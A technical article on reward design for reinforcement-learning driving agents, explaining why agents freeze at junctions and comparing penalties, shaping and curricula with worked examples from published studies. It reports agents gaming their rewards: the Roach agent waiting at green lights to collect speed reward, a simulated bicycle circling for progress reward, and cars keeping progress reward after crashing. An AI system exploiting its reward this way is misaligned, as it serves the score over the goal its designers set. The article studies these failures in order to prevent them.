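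PPO updates the policy using each action's advantage rather than its raw return. The advantage is Q − V, where V is the expected return from a situation under the current policy and Q is the expected return if the agent takes a particular action there first. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

For the beginner with C = 10 who goes half the time, V is −2.8. Going has an advantage of −2.8 and staying has an advantage of +2.8, so training reinforces staying even though it earns nothing. Each successful crossing reinforces going, with an advantage of 3.8, but crashes are more frequent and have an advantage of −7.2 each, which is larger in magnitude.

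As the agent stops trying to cross, V and the advantage of staying put both approach 0, so almost nothing in the agent's experience changes its policy. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in ordinary driving, where a large share of samples had an advantage near zero once the value estimates were accurate. The team discarded up to 80% of the samples, keeping those with larger advantages, to focus training on informative moments. A filter like this can't get a stopped agent to cross on its own, because it can only select from the attempts the agent makes.

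The algorithm also has to learn V, and errors in its estimates can discourage the agent from crossing. The advantage of accelerating for one step is roughly the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next situation, minus the value of the present one. If the network estimates the value of standing still as −0.5 and of rolling forward as −2, accelerating has an advantage of about −1.5 even though no crash has happened. The −2 may be left over from when the agent drove worse, but only more driving can correct it.

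Cornelisse and colleagues describe agents freezing this way in self-play, where one policy drives all the cars. Their simulator offers three ways of handling a collision.

| Option | After a collision | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The agent drives on and can collect further penalties | Varied experience, but agents may freeze |
| Stop | The agent stays where it crashed | Closest to reality, but other agents must learn to drive around it |
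| Remove | The agent leaves the scene, with no penalty | Values cannot become too pessimistic, but some situations are hard to reach |

Agents can learn to freeze under the "ignore" option. An agent that acts at random is far more likely to hit a road edge or another car than to reach its goal, so most of its early advantages are negative and its value estimate becomes too pessimistic. Training then suppresses the actions that led to penalties, such as strong acceleration, and the agents learn to stay on the road by standing still.

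If the simulator removes crashed agents without a penalty, they lose only the chance of arriving when they crash. In the one-decision model C is then 0, so the bracket can never be negative. Early advantages are mostly zero until an agent reaches its goal by accident, which Cornelisse and colleagues consider inevitable on small maps with enough exploration. However, the break-even collision probability rises to 100%, so crossing is worthwhile however likely a crash is, as long as the agent has some chance of arriving.

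The paper's main results use "ignore". With weights of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 per collision, an agent that collides once and still arrives earns 0.25, so even an unskilled agent can do better by driving than by standing still. With two collisions it earns −0.5. The paper's explanation of freezing is plausible and fits the model, but the paper does not report how often agents froze or under which weights.

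In self-play, an agent is also penalised for collisions it did nothing to cause, because other agents that are still learning drive into it. Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, penalised only the car at fault and found this important for stable training, though their published comparisons do not include a run without the rule. Under this rule the car behind is at fault, but in a typical side-on crash at a junction neither car is behind the other, so both would be penalised. When the rule clears a stationary car of fault, it also makes standing still more attractive, because the car no longer loses reward when another hits it.

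### Paying the agent to vary its actions

The remedy Cornelisse and colleagues suggest for freezing is enough exploration early in training, through a large enough entropy coefficient. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is zero if the agent always does the same thing and highest if every action is equally likely. Many algorithms add β times the entropy to the objective, where β is the entropy coefficient. In the one-decision model the slope becomes

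q(1 − q)[(1 − p)G − pC + β ln((1 − q)/q)]

The added term grows as q falls, so it eventually balances the negative expected return. For the beginner, whose expected return from going is −5.6, the chance of going settles at 1/(1 + e^(5.6/β)). Keeping that chance at 1% requires a β of about 1.2. With β = 0.1, the agent would go less than once in 10²⁴ episodes.

A bonus that large also makes the agent stop too often once it has learned to cross. When it crashes in only 1% of attempts, it should always go, but with β = 1.2 it would go only 68% of the time. A designer who relies on an entropy bonus therefore has to reduce it as the agent improves.

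Cornelisse and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0001 in their final runs. In the model, a bonus with that coefficient could not keep an agent moving even if each attempt lost just 0.01 on average. Their algorithm also rescales the advantages in each batch, which changes the comparison, but not enough to make 0.0001 matter. Their agents more likely kept moving because the penalty was mild, the goals were nearby and an agent could still reach its goal after a collision.

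Qiu and colleagues replaced the entropy bonus with a term that pulls the policy towards a fixed distribution of actions, centred on no change in acceleration or steering. This suits a highway, where most cars start at speed. But for a car stopped at a junction, the action at the centre of that distribution would be to stay stopped.

Randomly varying the reward between drivers can also keep some of them trying to cross. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave each simulated driver its own reward weights and trained one network on the experience of all of them, cautious and aggressive. Suppose beginners crash in 60% of attempts, G is 1, and the collision penalty varies evenly between 0 and 10. Crossing then has a positive expected reward for about one driver in fifteen, those with a penalty below 0.67. These drivers keep practising, and the others may gain their skill through the shared network.

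### Noise from rare crashes

An agent that has become good enough to cross can still go back to stopping, because rare, heavily penalised crashes make its updates erratic. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each episode's update is its return multiplied by the direction that would make its actions more likely. Noise in the return therefore directly affects the update, and the variance of that noise is roughly pC², where p is the probability of a crash and C is the penalty.

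For example, an agent that crashes once in 1,000 attempts, with G = 1 and C = 500, should cross, because its crash rate is below the break-even rate of 0.2%. Each attempt returns about 0.5 on average. If the agent learns from batches of 100 attempts, about 90% of the batches contain no crash and have an average return of 1. The other 10% average −4 or worse. About nine updates in ten therefore encourage crossing but carry no information about which attempts were risky, while the other one pushes hard towards stopping. After such a push, the agent makes fewer attempts, so it takes longer to collect the successes that would undo the push.

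The usual way to reduce noise in the updates is to subtract a baseline, such as the value estimate, from the return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem, because the algorithm has to estimate the baseline from the same rare crashes. Long episodes make the noise worse. Their merging task takes about 250 steps, and the simplest method penalises all 250 actions for a crash, including the sensible ones. Larger batches average out some of the noise, but Jaeger and colleagues found that PPO did worse with larger mini-batches under some popular driving rewards.

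### How DQN and PPO get stuck

Isele and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN) at their junctions. Value-based methods like this one learn to estimate Q for every action and normally take the action with the highest estimate, but they take a random action in a small share of steps to keep exploring.

A DQN agent stops when its estimate for going falls below its estimate for staying. Suppose it values going at 0.5 and staying at 0, and moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. One crash with C = 10 lowers the estimate for going to −0.55, and the agent no longer chooses to go. It then needs five successful crossings in a row to raise the estimate above 0. If random exploration makes it go in 5% of episodes, that takes about 100 episodes. With C = 100, it needs 23 successes and about 460 episodes.

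*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that this kind of pessimism is general. A learner that tries an option less often after bad results will underestimate it on average, because further trials correct its overestimates but it rarely revisits its underestimates. In one example, the option's reward averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive and once more if it is negative. The final estimate averages −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with a negative estimate. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias is five times as large. A heavier collision penalty also makes results more variable, so it should increase the bias.

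Denrell shows that the bias disappears as samples accumulate. A DQN agent with a fixed share of random actions keeps sampling, while a PPO agent's chance of going can shrink towards zero. DQN also reuses stored experience, so it can keep learning from its early attempts for a while after it stops making them. DQN should therefore recover more easily than PPO when there is a single wait-or-go decision.

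It loses much of this advantage when crossing takes a series of actions. Suppose the car needs five consecutive "accelerate" actions to enter the junction, and it has learned always to brake but picks one of three actions at random in 10% of steps. The chance of five accelerations in a row is about 1 in 24 million. PPO can do better as long as its policy still gives acceleration a reasonable probability at each step.

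These comparisons rest on simplified models, since neither Denrell nor Schaul and colleagues trained a driving agent. PPO also does not always stay stuck in a poor policy. *State Dropout-Based Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving at Unsignalized Intersections* describes PPO as slow to leave one, but its plain PPO agent still succeeded in 92.7% of tests at T-junctions.

### Agents that still wait after long training

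Recent self-play agents also stop when they should go, but not always because they gave up early in training. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, the car became blocked in 17% of test scenarios in CARLA, although its reward included a small bonus for moving. In some of these, the car pulled out to pass another and met an oncoming car, and both braked and stayed put. In others, it stopped halfway through a tight turn with enough room to finish it. The researchers suspect that such turns were unfamiliar to the car, which they had trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia.

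*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on whether further training gets a waiting agent to move. It starts with a policy already trained in self-play for 100 billion steps. On 1,000 highly interactive scenes, each run in eight kinds of traffic, this policy ran out of time in 23.1% of runs and caused a collision in only 3.8%. The paper's illustrations show one car nearly stopping and another barely moving before a right turn. The runs last only about nine seconds, so some of the timeouts may reflect slow driving instead of degenerate stopping.

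Another billion steps of PPO turned 4.9% of those timeouts into clean arrivals, compared with 45.9% for the paper's method on the same budget. The paper's method returns to a moment up to six seconds before the failure and retries with the same network in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. It then trains the normal style to imitate retries that succeed without causing new crashes for other cars.

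The method depended on changing the driving style during retries. On the benchmark's 100-point scale, the full method scored 66.6, while continued PPO scored 58.7. Retries in the original style scored 59.8, so the policy seldom found a way out by trying again as before. Yet simply switching the original network's style input from normal to aggressive raised its score from 58.5 to 69.9 and its rate of at-fault collisions from 3.75% to 4.38%. The network had learned to complete many of these scenes but did not do so in its normal style. Training one network on many driving styles evidently does not guarantee that a skill learned in one style will appear in another.

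Wei and colleagues also tried PPO on the same successful retries, and it scored 61.4, well below imitation. The one-decision model points to a possible reason. The policy-gradient slope contains the factor q(1 − q), while the slope for imitating a successful attempt contains only 1 − q. For an agent that goes 1% of the time, the imitation slope is therefore 100 times as large.

The experiment does not show whether waiting was a mistake under the policy's own reward. Wei and colleagues selected retries by whether the car arrived safely, not by their return under the normal driving style. If waiting had the higher return in some of those scenes, PPO correctly kept that behaviour, and the reward needs changing.

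## Choosing reward terms that make arriving worthwhile

When a reward favours stopping, most of the changes a designer can make to it either penalise the agent for taking time or reward it for distance and speed. These changes make stopping less attractive, but usually by making a crash more acceptable.

### Charging for time

Suppose the agent loses c at every step, the episode times out after T steps, and an attempt to cross takes k steps whether it ends in an arrival or a crash. An attempt then costs ck in addition to its outcome, while standing still costs cT. The break-even collision probability becomes

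(G + c(T − k)) / (G + C)

With G = 1, C = 10, c = 0.01, T = 200 and k = 50, the break-even collision probability is 2.5/11, or 22.7%, compared with 9.1% without a time penalty. The penalty makes attempts worthwhile at more than twice the risk, without making the agent a better driver.

The per-step penalty c also affects an agent that only has to choose between gaps. Waiting 100 steps for a safer gap lowers its reward by 1. If that gap cuts the crash probability by 5 percentage points, the lower risk raises expected reward by only 0.05 × 11 = 0.55, so the agent does better to go now. Each step of waiting counts as much as about 0.09 percentage points of crash risk, so choosing c also sets how the agent trades delay against crash risk.

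Without discounting, a single timeout penalty of 1.5 gives the same break-even figure as this time cost. At γ = 0.99, the break-even figure is 16.2% with the time cost but 12.1% with the timeout penalty, because discounting weakens the timeout penalty more.

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues also lists rewards that penalise a speed of zero. These act as a time penalty only while the car is stationary, so an agent can avoid them by creeping forward, while a car that stops to give way properly receives the full penalty.

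### When waiting costs more than a crash

An agent is penalised once for a crash but at every step for waiting. In the example above, if the time limit were more than 1,050 steps, standing still would bring a larger total penalty than a guaranteed crash.

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the result with a case from Knox and colleagues, in which a stationary obstacle blocks the car's path. A human driver would wait until the obstacle was gone, but the agent may drive into it because the penalties for making no progress eventually add up to more than the collision penalty.

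Discounting limits the total penalty for waiting forever to c/(1 − γ), where c is the time penalty per step. An immediate crash is therefore never the better choice if the collision penalty C is larger than that total. With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the total is 1, well below a collision penalty of 10. With γ = 0.999, it is 10, leaving no margin. A designer who raises the discount factor to make the agent less short-sighted should therefore recheck the time penalty.

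*Balancing Progress and Safety* argues that different weights may reduce the problem but cannot fully solve it, because a collision penalty gives no information about the risky actions that come before the crash. The inequality shows that a large enough C prevents this particular crash, but a larger C also lowers the break-even probability for crossing, which brings back the incentive to stop. This trade-off is a good reason to add a separate term for risk.

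### A reward with substantial weight on progress

The reward in Abouelazm and colleagues' 2025 paper has such a term. At every ordinary step the agent receives a weighted sum:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | distance covered, as a share of the most the car could cover in one step | 1 |
| Risk | closeness to the most dangerous vehicle or obstacle, in distance and in time to collision (negative) | 1 |
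| Traffic rules | −1 for a violation | 1 |
| Driving style | deviation from 4 m/s and from the lane centre (negative) | 0.25 |
| Comfort | acceleration, jerk and steering rate (negative) | 0.0625 |

The last step of an episode has its own reward. The agent receives 50 for arriving, or 25 if the car is too far from the centre of its lane. It loses 50 for leaving the road, and between 25 and 50 for a collision, depending on the car's speed at impact.

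The risk term draws on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for the distance a car must keep if the other driver does the worst thing physically possible. For vehicles on crossing paths, the term uses the time to collision and excludes anything more than seven seconds away.

Abouelazm and colleagues based the structure of their reward on rulebooks, which rank driving rules by priority and often put progress last. They moved progress up to the same level as risk because an agent with little weight on progress might learn to stand still permanently. With their weights, a car driving at 4 m/s with a top speed of 6 m/s earns 0.67 per step for progress. If progress had the same weight as comfort, the car would earn 0.04, and even a slight risk penalty would outweigh that.

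They also chose not to penalise timeouts, since a car at a junction sometimes needs to wait a long time. The reward's driving-style term still penalises waiting, because a stationary car is 4 m/s below the desired speed and loses 0.125 per step.

The experiment used junctions without signals in the CARLA simulator. The agents received a camera image and a laser scan, chose a target speed and a position in the lane, and learned with DQN. They trained at seven junctions and were tested at three others, with traffic at 50%, 75% and 100% of the maximum density. One group's reward included only the terms for traffic rules and progress, another's added terms for driving style and comfort, and the last group had the complete reward. All three groups had the same rewards for arriving, crashing and leaving the road. The table gives the results for the three densities in that order.

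| Reward | Arrived | Collided | Left the road | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and progress | 34 / 27 / 21% | 43 / 56 / 62% | 23 / 18 / 17% | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.2% |
| Also style and comfort | 64 / 46 / 36% | 36 / 54 / 63% | 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.0% | 0.3 / 0.5 / 1.0% |
| Complete, with risk | 73 / 61 / 48% | 20 / 31 / 39% | 7 / 9 / 13% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0% |

The paper reports that the risk term cut collisions by 21% on average compared with an otherwise identical reward. That figure is in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 40%. Departures from the road rose by nearly 10 points, offsetting part of the gain, and arrivals rose by 12 points.

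None of the rewards produced agents that stopped, even with a penalty for risk at every step, which could easily have kept a car away from the junction when other vehicles were near. Instead, the agents were too willing to cross. Arriving earns 50 and a crash at 4 m/s loses about 42, so on those two terms alone an attempt has a positive expected reward unless the chance of a crash is more than 54%. In the densest traffic, even the best agent crashed in 39% of its trials, which is still below that threshold. The team did not train an agent with a low weight on progress, so their warning about stationary agents rests on argument rather than experiment.

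### Paying for distance or speed

A progress reward gives an untrained agent something to learn from before it has ever reached its destination. The 2024 review points out that a car rewarded for any distance or speed can collect the reward while driving away from its destination. Rewarding a shorter straight-line distance to the destination is also unreliable, because roads bend and a correct route can lead away from the destination for a while. The review recommends measuring distance along the route.

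It is easy to choose a speed reward that makes a car drive too cautiously or too recklessly. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) first rewarded a car on a simulated highway for every second in which its speed was above zero. It learned to avoid collisions but drove too conservatively, probably because crawling earned as much as driving normally. They then rewarded acceleration and high speed instead. When that reward was large, the car only accelerated and soon crashed. They settled on 0.5 for accelerating or holding top speed and −1 for a collision. The paper gives no measurements for these stages, so it shows that these failures can happen but not which weights produce them.

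No choice of distance measure removes the flaw that Knox and colleagues found in the CARLA reward, which is that the agent keeps its progress reward after a crash. Let B be the total progress reward for a complete crossing, and suppose a crash comes after a fraction f of the way. The crashed car has earned fB − C, and break-even is

(G + B) / (G + C + (1 − f)B)

With an arrival reward of G = 1, a collision penalty of C = 10 and crashes happening halfway (f = 0.5), adding a total progress reward of B = 1 raises the break-even crash probability from 9.1% to 17.4%. With B = 20, a car that crashes halfway has already earned 10, which cancels the collision penalty. If B is above 20, a car that is sure to crash halfway earns more than one that parks. If the progress reward is a fixed amount per metre, B grows with the length of the route while C stays the same, so a reward that works at a single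 junction can fail on a drive across town.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that cannot change which policy is best. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every situation, such as the distance covered so far. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an additional

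F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is harmless, add up the extra rewards over an episode of N steps, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

When the shaping rewards are summed over an episode, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. This shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

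Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the extra reward must add up to zero around any loop, or the agent can gain reward by going round it. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls this happening to an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle, which received a reward for progress towards its goal and rode in circles. Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary, because any other kind of shaping reward changes the best policy in some task.

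The potential Φ must be zero at the end of the episode, and designers are most likely to forget this when the episode ends in a crash. Suppose a crossing is 20 metres long, Φ equals the metres covered, and there is no discounting. A car that crashes after 10 metres has collected 10 in shaping reward. If Φ drops to zero at the crash, the last step subtracts that 10, leaving the full collision penalty. If Φ stays at 10, the car keeps the shaping reward, which cancels out a collision penalty of 10. A plain progress reward has exactly this fault. With Φ set to zero at the end, a car that arrives also loses the shaping reward it collected, so the reason to arrive must come from G.

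The same applies to a car that has crept halfway out when time runs out. (An algorithm that treats a timeout as an interruption, and fills in the rest of the return with its value estimate, makes the correction through that estimate.)

Therefore, no amount of potential-based shaping can fix a reward under which stopping is the best policy, such as one that only penalises collisions. Shaping can help when the reward already favours crossing but the agent has failed to learn to cross.

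How much help to expect follows from two results. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial value estimates are higher by Φ. For a DQN-style agent, shaping is thus a more hopeful starting point, and enough early crashes can still wear it away. For PPO, a line of algebra leads to a similar conclusion. Once the value network has learned the shaped values, which equal V − Φ, the advantage of an action is

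r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Potential-based shaping can push a PPO agent towards the junction while the value network is still learning to account for it. After that, the potential cancels out and the shaping has no effect on average.

The sign of the potential also affects learning, though it doesn't change which policy is best. Suppose Φ is minus the distance still to go, the car is 20 metres from the far side, and γ = 0.99. Each step of standing still then earns a shaping reward of −20 × 0.99 + 20 = 0.2. If the car waits forever, the discounted sum of these rewards is 20, the same total that every other policy receives. But an untrained agent gets a steady reward for standing still, and has to discover by trial and error that moving brings the same total sooner. Setting Φ to the distance already covered avoids this.

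### The Roach reward and waiting at green lights

Some driving reward functions give a car reward even while it is stopped. One example is the function used to train Roach, a 2021 agent for the CARLA simulator that later work has often built on. It adds up separate terms for matching the desired speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules calculate at every step. A car stopped neatly in its lane has the right position and heading, so it loses reward only on the speed term.

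A car stopped at a red light loses no speed reward, because the desired speed there is zero. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that waits through the green phase soon collects the full speed reward again, with no risk of a collision. In one of their examples, after about 2 million training steps, the car stands at a green light at 0 m/s. In many training runs, the agent later stopped doing this. Even then, the finished agent tended to slow down before a green light, from 4 to 3 m/s in one example, and speed up after passing it. They presume that it was trying to catch the next red light.

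In this case, the agent gains by waiting even on an empty road, so lowering the collision penalty would not make it cross.

### CaRL's reward

Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward of their own agent, CaRL, around one quantity, the share of the route that the car has completed:

reward = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × p₁ × p₂ × … − terminal penalty

The factors p lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward while the car breaks a minor rule. Driving on the pavement or against traffic sets the reward to zero. Speeding reduces it gradually, down to zero at 8 km/h over the limit. Coming within a second of a predicted collision halves it for the next 500 steps.

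An episode ends when the agent makes a serious error, such as colliding, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, or taking a wrong turn. Only collisions and running a red light carry a terminal penalty, which is 1. The penalty is small because, according to the paper, a larger one would penalise the agent early in training for starting to drive. An episode also ends, without a penalty, if the car has not exceeded 0.1 m/s for 90 seconds.

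A stationary car is comfortable, legal and in its lane, but it gets no reward because the reward is multiplied by route completion, which is 0%. The total available is always 100 points, so the agent also has no endless source of reward like the red lights.

Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards by training PPO agents with each of them at different mini-batch sizes, meaning the number of recorded steps used to compute each update. They tested the agents on 36 routes of one to two kilometres with staged hazards. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

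| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, agents trained on the Roach reward did not drive at all on many routes. They collected the position and heading rewards and gave up the speed reward. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer.

The paper's hypothesis is that noise in the updates had helped agents escape the local optimum, and that larger batches average out this noise. Another possibility is that these agents were less far along in training, because a larger batch made from more simulated driving means fewer updates for the same amount of experience. The detail about steering fits that explanation. But results with CaRL's reward improved under the same change, so the choice of reward mattered in either case. At the small batch size the Roach reward did better,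 presumably because of its detailed guidance, so a designer with a small computing budget could reasonably choose it.

The full-scale agent trained on 300 million steps with a mini-batch of 16,384. It scored 64 and had 0.36 collisions with vehicles on the benchmark's measure, compared with 22 and 2.42 for Roach at its original settings. The improvement cannot be attributed to the reward alone, because this agent also had a wider field of view and 30 times as much experience.

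Some simulators can mask a reward's incentive to stand still. In a further trial on nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic, the team used a reward that added separate terms for comfort, speed-limit compliance and time to collision instead of multiplying them. A stationary car earns the maximum on all three. The agent drove anyway and scored about 2.5 points higher than with the standard reward, though it also had twice the training data. Cars in nuPlan start at the speed of the human driver in the recording, and a car that stops may get hit. In preliminary CARLA runs, an agent trained on the additive reward did worse, which the team attributes to the local optimum of not driving. They advise against using the additive reward in general.

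### A crash still earns more than never leaving

CaRL's reward removes the incentive to stop, but it fails the crash-versus-parked test because it can score a crashed car far above a parked one. A car that completes its route earns 100, one that crashes halfway earns 49 (50 for progress minus 1 for the crash), and one that never leaves earns 0. Crashing is worse than staying put only in the first 1% of the route, or the first 10 metres of a 1 km route.

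A small collision penalty can still teach caution, because a crash also loses the agent the reward for the rest of its route. Suppose 50 points lie beyond a junction and the collision penalty is 1 point. Trying to cross is better than never going at any crash probability below 98%. But if the agent can count on a gap with a 2% risk turning up later, it should refuse anything riskier now, since the reward itself doesn't penalise waiting.

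Discounting weakens this patience considerably. CaRL trains with γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, so a reward ten seconds away counts for 37% of its size. On a one-kilometre route at the agent's average speed of 16.4 km/h, the discounted value of the road ahead is about 4.6 points. On this estimate, an agent does better to accept a crash risk of up to 52% than to wait ten seconds for a perfectly safe gap. For a two-second wait, the figure is 15%. These rough figures assume a steady drive after the junction. Even if a reward has no explicit time penalty, the discount factor can penalise waiting heavily. Jaeger and colleagues rely on this effect to make the agent hurry.

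The nuPlan version behaves differently because 60 of its 100 points are a survival bonus. The team added the bonus because agents had become aggressive, since they had no reward left to lose once they had finished the route. A car that stops at once and stays unharmed for the full 15 seconds earns 60, while one that crashes halfway through the time and the route earns just under 50. This version passes the test, and driving is still the better choice for any agent that crashes in fewer than 79% of its episodes. A reward can therefore rank parking above crashing without making parking attractive to beginners, provided that arriving earns much more than either.

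For CARLA, the team chose this reward because they wanted it to have the same best policy as the benchmark's driving score, which also gives nothing to a parked car and a reduced score to one that crashes on the way.

### Training with no collision penalty

*DriveVLM-RL* sets the collision penalty to zero. Its reward uses vision-language models, which are neural networks that relate images to text. During training, they compare the scene with descriptions such as a clear road or two cars that have collided, and produce a safety score between 0 and 1. The car's desired speed is its top speed multiplied by this score. The reward at each step is the product of four factors: how close the car is to its desired speed, how well it keeps to the lane, its heading, and its stability.

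The researchers retrained this agent and two others, VLM-RL and ChatScene-PPO, without any collision penalty. ChatScene-PPO has a reward for smooth driving. Hitting another vehicle still ended the episode, but hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist did not, so the agent could keep driving. The researchers then ran the agents on ten test routes. The table shows averages over three training runs.

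| Agent | Arrivals, with / without penalty | Collisions per trial, with / without penalty | Impact speed without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 40% / 47% | 0.60 / 0.53 | 3.9 km/h |
| VLM-RL | 40% / 40% | 0.10 / 0.13 | 4.6 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% / 50% | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.7 km/h |

Removing the penalty made little difference. Most of the changes were no larger than the spread between runs, so the penalty had probably not been contributing much. For collisions with vehicles, this is because the agent receives a reward of up to 1 per step while it drives, so a crash that ends the episode costs it future reward even without an explicit penalty.

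Collisions with pedestrians and two-wheelers carried no such penalty, and the results for them are less reassuring. During training, the DriveVLM-RL agents hit 476 of them on average, compared with 608 for VLM-RL and 556 for ChatScene-PPO. DriveVLM-RL had the lowest count, but it varied widely between runs, and its agents also covered less distance per episode. A signal about risk evidently reduced these collisions but did not come close to preventing them.

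The reward also leaves some incentive to stop. A stationary car that is straight in its lane earns 1 minus the safety score at each step, so its reward rises as the scene appears more dangerous. Multiplying the terms does not prevent this, because distance covered is not one of the factors. In the test without a penalty, at least 30% of DriveVLM-RL's trials ended with neither an arrival nor a collision. On roads with no other vehicles, the agent trained with the penalty had no collisions and arrived in 70% of trials, so the other 30% also ended with neither. The researchers do not report how many of these cars stood still and how many strayed from their lane.

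### The terms side by side

| Reward term | Effect on stopping | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Time cost per step | Makes waiting expensive and raises the break-even probability | Riskier gaps become worthwhile; on a blocked road, crashing can cost less than waiting |
| Timeout penalty | Same as a time cost without discounting, weaker with it | Penalises necessary waits |
| Penalty for zero speed | Removes the advantage of standing still | Creeping avoids it; a car giving way pays it |
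| Reward for distance along the route | Pays the agent for setting off | The car keeps the reward after a crash, so on long routes it can outweigh the collision penalty |
| Reward for speed | Weak if any movement counts, strong if only high speed does | Overcaution in one case, early crashes in the other |
| Reward for matching a target speed | Discourages stopping only where the target is well above zero | Can pay the car to wait, as at red lights |
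| Potential-based shaping | Can help a stuck learner; cannot change a best policy of stopping | Acts as a plain progress reward if the potential is not zero after a crash |
| Risk penalty near other vehicles | Could encourage stopping; did not when progress had equal weight | More departures from the road in the one comparison |
| Route completion multiplied by rule factors, with a small terminal penalty | A parked car earns nothing | A crash partway earns more than never leaving; needs large mini-batches to do well |
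| No collision penalty, but a crash ends the episode | Removes the direct penalty for trying | Gives no protection to anyone whose injury does not end the episode |

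## Getting the agent through its early crashes

To keep a collision penalty severe enough for real traffic, a designer has to change the training rather than the reward. The training has to bring the agent's crash rate below the break-even rate before the agent stops trying to cross.

### Raising the penalty as the agent improves

Knox and colleagues propose a collision penalty that grows during training until it reaches its true value, so the agent finishes training on the real task and the temporary reduction doesn't change which policy is best. They also advise designers to define the true reward separately from any temporary changes and to report the return with and without those changes.

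They give no schedule, but the break-even formula can supply one. If standing still earns 0, an attempt pays whenever C is below G(1 − p)/p. A penalty right at that limit gives the agent no reason to go, so the designer needs a margin. One choice is to keep break-even at twice the measured crash rate, which means setting

C = G/(2p) − G

The average attempt then earns exactly G/2 at any crash rate up to 50%. Above 50%, the formula gives a negative number, so the penalty should be zero. The table applies this rule to the beginner from the one-decision model, whose crash rate starts at 60% and halves every 100 attempts, with G = 1 and a true penalty of 10.

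| Attempts so far | Crash rate | Penalty at which trying stops paying | Scheduled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 100 | 30% | 2.3 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 15% | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 300 | 7.5% | 12.3 | 5.7 |
| 372 | 4.5% | 21 | 10 |

Every attempt on this schedule has a positive expected return. With a constant penalty of 10, the same agent has a negative expected return on each of its first 272 attempts.

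If the penalty rises too fast, attempts to cross lose reward on average, as they did when the agent was a beginner. Suppose the designer raises the penalty from 10 straight to its true value of 100 when the crash rate is 4.5%. The average attempt goes from a gain of 0.5 to a loss of 3.6, and the agent needs another 220 attempts to get below the new break-even crash rate of 1.0%. With a learning rate of 0.02, its chance of trying to cross falls from 78% to 18% during those attempts. It recovers in the model, but with a bigger jump or slower progress it could stop trying altogether. Under the rule, the penalty could not have risen to 100 until the crash rate had fallen to 0.5%.

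The schedule has to use crashes per attempt. An agent that is giving up crashes in fewer episodes because it rarely tries to cross. If it tries in 10% of episodes and crashes in 30% of those attempts, it crashes in only 3% of episodes. A schedule based on that 3% would set the penalty at about 16 instead of the correct 0.67, and the agent would stop trying to cross altogether.

Low crash rates also take a long time to confirm. As a rule of thumb, after n attempts without a crash, the designer can be 95% confident that the crash rate is below 3/n. Raising the penalty to 10 therefore takes 66 crash-free attempts, raising it to 1,000 takes about 6,000, and raising it to 100,000 takes about 600,000. Fast simulators can run 600,000 attempts, but those with realistic graphics may be too slow. With a DQN agent, the designer also has to recalculate the crash rewards in its stored experience whenever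 the penalty changes.

*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same idea to a four-legged robot, which could learn to stand still because that kept several penalties low. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by a factor that rose slowly from 0 to 1 during training, so the robot learned to follow speed commands, however badly, before it learned to follow them well.

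*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports a controlled comparison of constant and gradually increasing penalties for failure. The agent kept a separate value estimate for each part of its reward. Early in training, its estimate for moving forward was near zero, and the penalty for failure had more influence on its behaviour. Across 10 runs, raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1 over training produced significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 updates than a constant weight did. The test did not involve traffic, and early progress is not the same as final performance, but the result supports the mechanism fairly directly. Separate value estimates would also be useful for diagnosing why a car stays stationary.

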